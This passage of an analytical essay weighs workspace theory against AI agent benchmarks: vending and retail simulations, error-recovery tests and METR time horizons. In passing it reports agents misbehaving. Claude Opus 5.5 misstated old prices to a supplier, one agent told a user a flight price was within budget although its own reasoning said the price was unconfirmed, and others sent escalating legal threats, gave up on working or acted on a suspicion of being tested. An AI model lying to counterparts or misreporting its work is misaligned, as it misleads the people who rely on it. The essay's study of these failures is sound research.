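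Most of these steps make some sense given the one before. A fee charged to a closed business, for example, would be suspicious. In the running-sum experiments, Serval's model likewise kept counting from a planted 111 as if it were right. The vending agent had more chances to find its mistake, since it could have checked the storage again at any time.

Other models made the same first mistake and then failed differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began to write that it was using a tool without calling one, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

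A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and gave no useful replies for hundreds of messages. It then began narrating its situation as a story, in which the agent rereads an old email and notices the date. From that date it worked out that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock them, and it started selling again.

### Good averages, bad runs

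The table gives average and worst net worth, and the average day on which each model stopped selling and filled its 30,000-token memory.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | never, in 67 days | n/a |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
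| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human player on average, and in its best run it detected that sales rose at weekends, which the person never noticed. But it made money in only three of its five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash made all its sales in one run, and its other four failed within a few days. Only one person played, so the results don't show how much people vary, although the player thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they tried.

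Backlund and Petersson asked whether agents broke down because their memory had filled up, but a memory limit alone would not produce their results. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day memory filled was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days with a full memory. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000.

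The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and worst scores are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. Across the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.8, and five of them stopped selling within 15 days after their memory filled, so forgetting may have contributed. The transcripts are better evidence against a memory limit. Agents misread order confirmations from a few days earlier, even though a memory that takes 50 days to fill has plenty of room for them.

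### Do newer models still loop?

These were models from early 2025, and the best current ones do far better. Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, has since made the simulation harder, with suppliers that overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. The agent now has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its bank balance after a full year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428.

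In the 2025 test, every model used its tools much less after about day 120. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the leading models now tend to use them at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of error of $1,074 either way. If even one of its runs had ended with nothing, that margin would have been about three times as wide, so it is very unlikely that any of them collapsed completely. Newer agents also keep pursuing low prices late in the year, sometimes dishonestly. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old prices had been about a fifth lower than they really were.

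Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result, though nobody has measured a person doing this.

A questionable belief can also shape an agent's decisions for a whole year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th while suspecting throughout that it was being tested. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Unlike the belief about the false delivery, this suspicion was correct, but it influenced the agent's actions in a similar way.

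### A year of online retail

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still stall in a more demanding simulated shop. The agent runs an online store for 365 simulated days, choosing from 98,843 products taken from a Chinese wholesale site. It pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders but gets the customer's money days later, and refunds and bad reviews also arrive late. The agent gets two chances to act each day. Eight models each did three runs in a bare loop called ReAct and three in Hermes, a framework that adds planning, memory and code, for 48 runs in all.

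Three people with no experience of online selling finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, 27.3% of the human average. A simple script that replaced products that were not selling with ones from the daily market report made 24,480 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations. The comparison with people is not exact, because they used a dashboard and spread their simulated year over five days. But the interface is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

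Many agents gradually stopped working. During each agent's least active 30 days, the share of opportunities at which it used any tool ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%, depending on the agent. The people and the script used one every time. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, and then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities, although it still had useful actions available.

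Other agents stayed active but managed fewer parts of the business. Shi and colleagues call this "control-loop narrowing." The agent reacts to news from suppliers but rarely looks for new products or changes a price on its own initiative. As Qwen3.7-Max made fewer tool calls in ReAct, the share that were supplier checks grew from 14% to 34%.

Saved notes could prolong a mistake. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Each product in this simulation has its own demand, so the removals gained nothing. The agent still cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the last day as day 285 and stopped filling empty slots. It corrected itself only after day 285 had passed and the simulation kept running. Agents still finished with 53% more on average in Hermes than in ReAct,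 so the extra tools, including memory, helped more than they hurt.

Inactivity explains only part of the gap between agents and people. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely missed a chance to act in ReAct, yet it earned less there than in Hermes, where it was less active. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of online selling, also found failures that have little to do with agents becoming less active over time. Four of its 18 models went bankrupt in some runs, and two GPT-5.5 runs ended as early as day 17, before earning any revenue.

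### Perseveration after frontal damage

In 1963 the psychologist Brenda Milner gave the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to patients who had had part of the frontal lobe surgically removed. When the sorting rule changed, they often kept using the old one, no matter how many times they heard "wrong".

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess showed in 1991 that frontal damage can also disrupt ordinary errands. In their Multiple Errands Test, three patients went to a shopping street with a list of things to buy and find out, and rules such as not entering a shop without buying something. The patients did well on intelligence tests, but they broke more rules than healthy people and left more errands undone. Shallice and Burgess suggested that the patients had trouble setting up mental "markers", which flag a coming event as needing a departure from routine. A vending agent could use such a marker to check that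 an order has arrived before sending the worker to the machine.

Shallice and Donald Norman had already proposed a general explanation in 1980. In their model, people have many learned action routines. Things they see or have just done activate these routines, which inhibit one another until the strongest controls what the person does. That is enough for familiar work. When a situation is new, or a habit would lead to a mistake, a supervisory attentional system influences the choice indirectly by strengthening some routines and weakening others, much as the workspace in the 1998 Stroop simulation strengthened the ink units.

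Without the supervisory system, the strongest routine keeps being selected, and the person perseverates. If no routine is strong, whatever is in front of the person sets off the next action. The model can therefore explain both an agent that sends the same email every day and one that only reacts to supplier news. Norman and Shallice linked supervision with deliberate, conscious control, but their mechanism doesn't require consciousness. Any process that could adjust the strength of the routines could do the supervising. A workspace theorist can answer that the supervisory system is the workspace under another name, but even then, an agent that fails for lack of supervision doesn't show that control depends on broadcasting information throughout the system.

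The comparison with patients works best where an agent keeps to a pattern despite feedback. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept threatening a supplier who had already delivered. Several models in *MerchantBench* behaved similarly to patients taking the card test. All the shops began with little cash and stocked cheap goods. As their cash grew, the people running shops tried more expensive products and kept a mix of prices, while GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 mostly stayed in the original price range.

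But the cause may be different. A patient who perseverates has a damaged brain, whereas the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with nothing removed, ran one machine well and reported another to the FBI. The runs differed in the history in the model's context, where the false belief was written down for the model to read and continue. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max also recovered without any change to the models, when a date revealed the mistake. These failures seem to come more from the text the model was continuing than from a missing component.

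### Habit against the instruction

The early-2025 loops fit the prediction about habit well, because the instruction was very easy to find. Whenever o3-mini failed to use a tool, the next message was an instruction to use its tools. It replied that it was about to do so, in the same useless form as before. This resembles goal neglect, but a model that simply continued the text in front of it would do the same, since every failed attempt added another example to copy.

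Claude 3.5 Sonnet's breakdown fits less well, because the agent was not following a habit when it misread the delivery date, and much of what it did next was reasonable given that mistake. Baars's version of workspace theory might explain this better, since it predicts trouble at obstacles. On that view, the good runs went well because they met few obstacles. One could test this by counting how often the successful agents also sent the worker too early and then simply waited.

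The *MerchantBench* script complicates the prediction further. It had no workspace, but it checked its shop every day for a year because its programmers had fixed its routine. Keeping at a job therefore does not require a workspace, and an agent that gives up may have some other fault. The script adapted poorly, however. Its products hardly followed the seasons, while the people's choices matched demand much better in winter than in June. The models mostly fell in between. Claude Opus 4.8 chose products that suited demand better as the year went on, even as its range shrank from an average of 37 products to 12. It adapted in one part of the job while persisting with a harmful policy in another, which is hard to explain by the lack of a single system controlling both.

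## Tool-use tests: whether agents notice and correct their errors

An agent needs four abilities to recover from a mistake, and it can have some without the others. It must detect that something has gone wrong, locate the step responsible, undo the damage, and avoid repeating the mistake. In the invoice run, the agent would have to realise that a file name breaks the rules, trace the problem to the "-2" it added at file 23, ask before repairing the name, and stop to ask the next time two names clash.

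The third prediction is that a system without a workspace either fails to notice its errors or registers them without changing what it does next. Experiments on people show which of the four abilities depend on awareness.

### What people need awareness for

When someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, scalp electrodes record a dip in voltage within about a tenth of a second, even without outside feedback. Psychologists call this dip the error-related negativity. A slower positive wave, the error positivity, follows a few tenths of a second after the mistake.

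In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people to look away from a light that appeared suddenly to one side. Participants' eyes often jumped towards the light and then quickly corrected course, and in many cases the participants did not notice. The early brain signal was about as large for unnoticed errors as for noticed ones. The later wave was much larger for noticed errors, and people slowed down on the next trial only after errors they had noticed. Some later studies have found that the early signal is weaker when people miss the error.

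Lucie Charles, Dehaene and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in 2013. Their participants judged whether a briefly flashed, masked digit was larger or smaller than five. The early signal appeared only when people had seen the digit, but even when they hadn't, they could guess better than chance whether they had answered wrongly. Charles and her colleagues proposed that people consciously check their response against the one they intended, and also unconsciously estimate how likely the response was to be right.

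The two results are compatible. People in the eye-movement experiment had seen the light and knew where they should look, but did not notice their own error. Those in the digit experiment did not know the right answer. The early signal therefore seems to require conscious access to the correct response, but not awareness of the error.

Slowing after errors is a less reliable sign of awareness than the 2001 result suggests. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists type words, and secretly changed the text on the screen to correct some mistakes and insert others the typists hadn't made. The typists mostly judged their typing by what the screen showed, but their fingers slowed only after the real mistakes. People also slow down after rare events that are not errors, so slowing may partly reflect surprise.

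People can therefore correct a slip quickly, slow down, and have a rough sense of being wrong without being aware of the error. They need awareness to report the error, and probably to plan a repair that takes several steps. A fair test of the third prediction should check for planned repairs, because a system without a workspace might still make quick automatic ones.

### A small model on two tests

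In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, corrected its mistakes on two tests, then tried to raise that rate through training. In BFCL-v3, the model handles a series of requests that require changes to stored data, such as travel bookings. In τ²-bench, it serves a simulated customer and has to follow company policy. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every clearly wrong step and judged whether a later step had corrected it.

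| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Faulty steps later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Faulty runs with every error corrected | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The model corrected a similar share of faulty steps in both tests, but it almost never repaired a whole run in τ²-bench. One likely reason is that those runs contained more errors, and a full repair requires fixing all of them.

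Li and Cai averaged the judge's labels over three rounds, which reduces inconsistency but would not remove a consistent bias. They report no comparison with human labels, and AI judges are often wrong about single steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs, and three leading models agreed with the final human labels only 67 to 72% of the time. Li and Cai used a different model as their judge. The recovery figures for Qwen3-8B are therefore approximate, and they don't show whether the model missed its errors or noticed them and failed to fix them.

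An agent can correct one error and, within a few steps, notice another problem without acting on it. In a run that Li and Cai present as an example of recovery, the agent has to set a spending limit worth 20,000 yuan. It enters 20,000 as a dollar amount, writes that this was a mistake, and changes it to $2,857.14. The user then asks for a flight costing no more than $2,500. The agent books one and notes in its reasoning that it cannot confirm the price, but tells the user that the cost is within the allowed range.

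Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors Qwen3-8B made but hardly changed the share of errors it recovered from. Li and Cai's method, which trains the model on runs that resume from a mistake with a hint, raised both recovery rates by another 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. These results suggest that avoiding errors and recovering from them are different skills, at least in a model of this size.

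### Errors with a message attached

Larger models recover far more often when they receive a signal that an action has failed. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 96 runs in which coding agents turned visual designs into working web pages. Agents using GPT-5.2 recovered from 74.0% of their errors, those using Claude Opus 4.6 from 71.1%, and those using Gemini 3.1 Pro from 63.6%. But 71% of the errors were failed tool calls, such as requests for missing files, which usually produce an error message. The recovery rate was above 85% after structured messages like a compiler's, but only 17% after ambiguous signs of a configuration problem.

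In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors agents made in desktop and web tasks. Two AI models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on the desktop and 32.8% on the web, though different models did the two sets of tasks. On the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9%, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the figures still show that Qwen3-8B is a poor guide to what agents in general can do.

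When an agent visibly recognised an error and later fixed it, it usually recognised the error within about one step. The time to fix it varied more, and the slowest desktop recovery took 78 steps. These timings come only from errors that the agents eventually fixed. The hardest errors to detect are probably among those they never fixed, so the timings are weak evidence that detection is easier than correction.

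In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of having noticed anything, so recovery alone is not evidence of detection. Duan and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then chooses the product that meets the requirements. Such recoveries are a little like the eye movements that people correct without noticing.

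### Errors that look like successes

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested detection and correction more directly. They collected 129 mistakes agents had made in their own attempts at tasks, restored the situation just after each mistake, and had other models continue from there. In one typical case, an agent had turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. The system had returned a success message, so the next model had to work out from the record that something was wrong.

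Each model faced the same mistakes with four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, that notice plus the action's location, or a full repair plan. If agents failed mainly at detection, the notice should have helped a lot. The table shows how many of the τ²-bench errors the models corrected.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol, 38 runs | The other 11 models, 417 runs |
|---|---|---|
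| None | 9 | 0 |
| Notice of an error | 11 | 0 |
| Location of the error | 14 | 0 |
| Repair plan | 16 | 38 |

Being told that there was an error, and where, made no difference for 11 of the 12 models. Error notices and locations also did little in the other two sets of tasks, while a plan helped in all three sets. These models may well have failed to detect the errors by themselves, but detecting them would not have been enough.

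GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of τ²-bench runs without a repair plan, including runs in which it had received a notice or the location. No other model did so in more than 6%. It corrected far fewer errors than it reported, but many of them may have been impossible to correct. The researchers could demonstrate a fix for only 18 of the 38 errors, so 16 corrections is probably close to the limit. Each further kind of help let it correct two or three more errors, so no single ability limited its corrections.

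Across the two sets of tasks it attempted, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered 16% of the time without help and 27% with a plan. Full recovery meant correcting the error, doing no further damage and finishing the task. In τ²-bench, it also meant telling the user. These rates include errors that nobody could have fixed. When Dokme and colleagues counted only τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, the best model with a plan fully recovered 54% of the time.

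An agent can also finish its task without repairing its error. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer applications, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. A benchmark that scores only task completion would count these runs as successes.

The models mostly continued from another model's mistakes, which limits the comparison with people. The brain's early signal arises when someone's own action differs from what they intended. A model that takes over a transcript never formed the original intention, so it can only infer the mistake from the record. The 74% figure also relies on an AI judge that the researchers did not check against human judgments for this measure.

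### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a full record of an agent's run, models are unreliable at locating errors. Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label each step of a run as helpful, neutral or harmful, and scored separately whether the models found the first error. The models too often called steps correct. They also had trouble telling a wrong step from harmless exploration, such as opening a valid web page that turns out to be unavailable.

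In question-answering tasks, the first error often came at the start, through faulty reasoning or formatting. In tasks with many tool calls, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy. To locate such an error, an agent has to connect a recent action with a rule it read much earlier.

An early mistake is particularly harmful if the agent treats it as fact in later steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted failures from more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models into seven categories, one of which covers errors that build up this way. In one example, a command fails silently and the agent then issues others that depend on it. In another, a database agent does not exclude deleted records from an early table, and every later calculation uses that table.

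Such errors are not the main cause of failure in that study. Poor division of a task into subtasks, limited memory and overlooked instructions together account for a large part of the failures. An AI judge assigned the categories and agreed closely with one human on 40 runs (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the category boundaries are not very firm.

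Fan and colleagues conclude that failed runs result from an accumulation of mistakes, not from a single one. In failed runs on GAIA, for example, 62.6% of steps were labelled wrong. But their labelling rule counts every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects that error. One early mistake followed by many sensible steps that depend on it would produce a similar percentage, so the figure does not show whether agents made many errors or made one and never corrected it.

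### Why a weaker model can correct a larger share

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a more accurate model corrected a smaller share of its own errors than a less accurate one. On 500 school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's chat model answered 94% correctly and then fixed 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%) when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and fixed 45 of its 168 errors (26.8%).

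Li suggests that the stronger model's errors are "deeper". By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while 77% of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. A slip in calculation is easy to find by doing the sum again, but someone who has misread the question may check every line and still get the wrong answer.

This pattern could appear even if the stronger model were better at correcting every kind of error, because it has already solved the easy problems and its remaining errors come from harder ones. A fair comparison requires giving both models the same errors. Dokme and colleagues did this, and the strongest model corrected the most. With only 30 DeepSeek errors, the difference in Li's data could also be due to chance. The models were older and answered questions without tools, so the result is weak evidence about agents.

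In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, but Haiku corrected slightly more of its errors (29%) than GPT-3.5 did. This is limited evidence that detection and correction are independent, because the detection test used only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Haiku may also have corrected some errors by solving the problem again, without identifying what was wrong.

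### Overlooking one's own mistakes

Models find errors more easily in others' work than in their own. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 968 tool-use conversations containing planted errors. The models reliably identified the user's errors, but they did much worse when they had to find and repair their own earlier mistakes than when they criticised someone else's conversation.

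Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed that missing knowledge does not explain this. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and measured the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error) / (accuracy after user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. A drop from 80% to 20%, for example, is a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

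Adding one word would not give a model a workspace it lacked, so the blind spot more likely has another cause. Tsui attributes it to training examples that almost never show writers correcting their own mistakes. Training on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%, which supports that explanation.

The planted errors make the problem look easier to solve than it is. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only about 4 to 11% of them. The models may therefore have lacked the knowledge to recognize most of their natural errors.

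### Acting differently afterwards

Duan and colleagues found 200 pairs of errors in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the later error was of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time.

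This may be right, but some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent that has fixed one of them will probably fix the next. The pairs also include cases where agents repeated a type of error they had already corrected. Measuring learning properly would require comparing how often agents make a type of error after correcting it with how often they make it otherwise.

Agents sometimes undo corrections. In 84 BFCL runs, an agent with a plan corrected the error at some point, but in 13 of those runs it later reversed the correction. When Dokme and colleagues made the correction themselves before handing over, the agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

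Writing a critique does not guarantee a better second attempt either. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write valid scientific test questions, criticise them, and revise them. The revisions brought only modest gains, even though the models had their own criticism available in the text. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

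### Detection or correction?

The third prediction does not hold for agents in general. Leading models often repair errors that produce a clear message, and GPT-6.1-sol frequently reported errors that had looked like successes. It also corrected some of these without help, which required it to recognise that its last action was wrong and work out how to reverse it. People probably need conscious access for this kind of planned repair. An agent's report of an error shows that the information is available for reasoning and action, whether or not the agent feels anything about the error.

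Weaker models fit the prediction better when nothing in the environment signals a problem. They rarely mentioned the errors they inherited, and some kept changing the same phone line. Workspace theory could explain why the errors went unnoticed, but not as well why a notice made so little difference. The notice and the repair plan both reached the model as text in its context, and the plan changed what many models did. Text could therefore influence their actions, but they lacked a way to get from "something is wrong" to a suitable repair.

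Limited skill at repairs, and training that seldom includes them, is a simpler explanation for failed repairs than the lack of a workspace. A workspace theorist might reasonably answer that working out a repair means combining several pieces of information in a chain of steps, which Dehaene still thinks requires conscious access. But the same models work through other chains of steps when they do their tasks, so they would need to have a workspace for ordinary work and lose it when a repair is needed.

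Some models reported the error and still did not fix it. With a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its τ²-bench runs but never corrected it. It may only have been repeating the plan's instruction to explain the error. If it did register the mistake, its failure would resemble goal neglect, and a missing workspace would explain it no better than it explains goal neglect.

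## Longer and longer tasks: what brought failure rates down

Agents are still poor at repairing many of their errors, but they finish far longer tasks than they used to. In March 2025, the best public model had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, the best models had the same chance on tasks of up to 27 hours. Anyone who thinks that long tasks require a global workspace and that agents lack one has to explain this growth.

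### How METR measures a time horizon

Both figures come from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

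chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours without prior knowledge of the project. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If a global workspace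 helps with any office work, it should help with this kind of task.

The table gives some of the estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with their 95% intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
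| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated horizons of up to 27 hours and found that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. The first and last horizons in the series were measured on different sets of tasks, so the growth between them is less exact than it appears.

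The human times are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the earlier set that were supposed to take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

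The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Almost all the growth since March 2025 has been in the harder range above 30 minutes.

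### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

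This is the compounding formula from the running-sum experiment, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of 8.7 hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Ord calculated that when horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the recent pace, that gap would be a little under two years.

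Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life formula predicts. The formula puts them at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour in February 2026, a ratio of 0.07. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting the following month, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but agents do seem to fail more often on moderately long tasks than a half-life would predict.

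On long tasks, people depart from the formula in the other direction, succeeding more often than it predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the success rate at 12 hours under a constant failure rate, but that seems to be a slip. By the paper's own rule, doubling the length squares the chance of success, which gives 25% at 3 hours, 6.25% at 6 and only 0.4% at 12. The gap between people and the half-life model is therefore much larger than the paper reports.

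Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting subtasks that went wrong. He also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on correction. METR's human curve combines people of different ability, and a mixture of fast and slow decays falls off more slowly than a single decay would.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with people at each task length instead of using a fixed success rate. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so an agent could match them at every length and still fall below 50% at some point. The comparison seems right for judging whether agents have caught up with people, but it matters less for finding out why agents fail.

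### Ord changes his mind

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with a curve that has one more number in it, a shape s:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^s)

If s is 1, the failure rate stays constant, as in the half-life model. If s is above 1, the rate rises as a task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine, and if s is below 1, it falls. Hamilton estimated s to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

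The next table applies these shapes to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column is for a task eight times as long, about five working weeks.

| Shape | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 216 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 22% |

An agent with a shape of 0.6 does better on very long tasks than its half-life suggests, and worse on short ones. The figures for 99% reliability deserve little trust, because they imply that a person who completes 27-hour jobs half the time would fail one in a hundred jobs that take a second, which isn't true. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more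 very short tasks and a single broken task could spoil the result. So nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with the reliability a hospital or a bank would want.

The shape is relevant to the first of the four predictions. If agents lost their goal as the instruction receded, or if each error made the next more likely, the failure rate should rise during a task and s should be above 1. Hamilton found that the failure rate fell and s was below 1 for every model.

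METR's tasks differ too much for that to be strong evidence. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of failing, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. The outcome on most of these tasks evidently depended on whether they contained something GPT-5 couldn't do. Length is then partly a proxy for difficulty, since a longer task is more likely to include a part the agent can't do.

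A mixture of easy and hard tasks also pushes the estimated shape parameter below 1, for the same reason that a mixture of people does. The mixture could therefore hide a failure rate that rises within each run. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Settling it would require knowing when in each run the fatal mistake happened, but the horizon data record only whether the run succeeded.

### Work that no program can mark

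The growth is much less impressive on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. In one such task in METR's 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. In another, they graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, none of the designs was clearly useful to METR's staff, and the models graded arguments less well than people did.

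Even in programming, passing a test is easier than doing the job. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

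In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google have published for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam based the projections on a general index of ability rather than METR's measurements, and real requests may include some that nobody could fulfil. Still, the ratios would have to be far too high for the gap to disappear.

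Unlike METR's tasks, messy work gives the agent no clear signal when it goes wrong, and developers have trouble training models on it because a program can't mark it. Lacking a global workspace would not obviously make such work harder for an agent than a 27-hour programming task, which also takes planning and memory.

### A million moves

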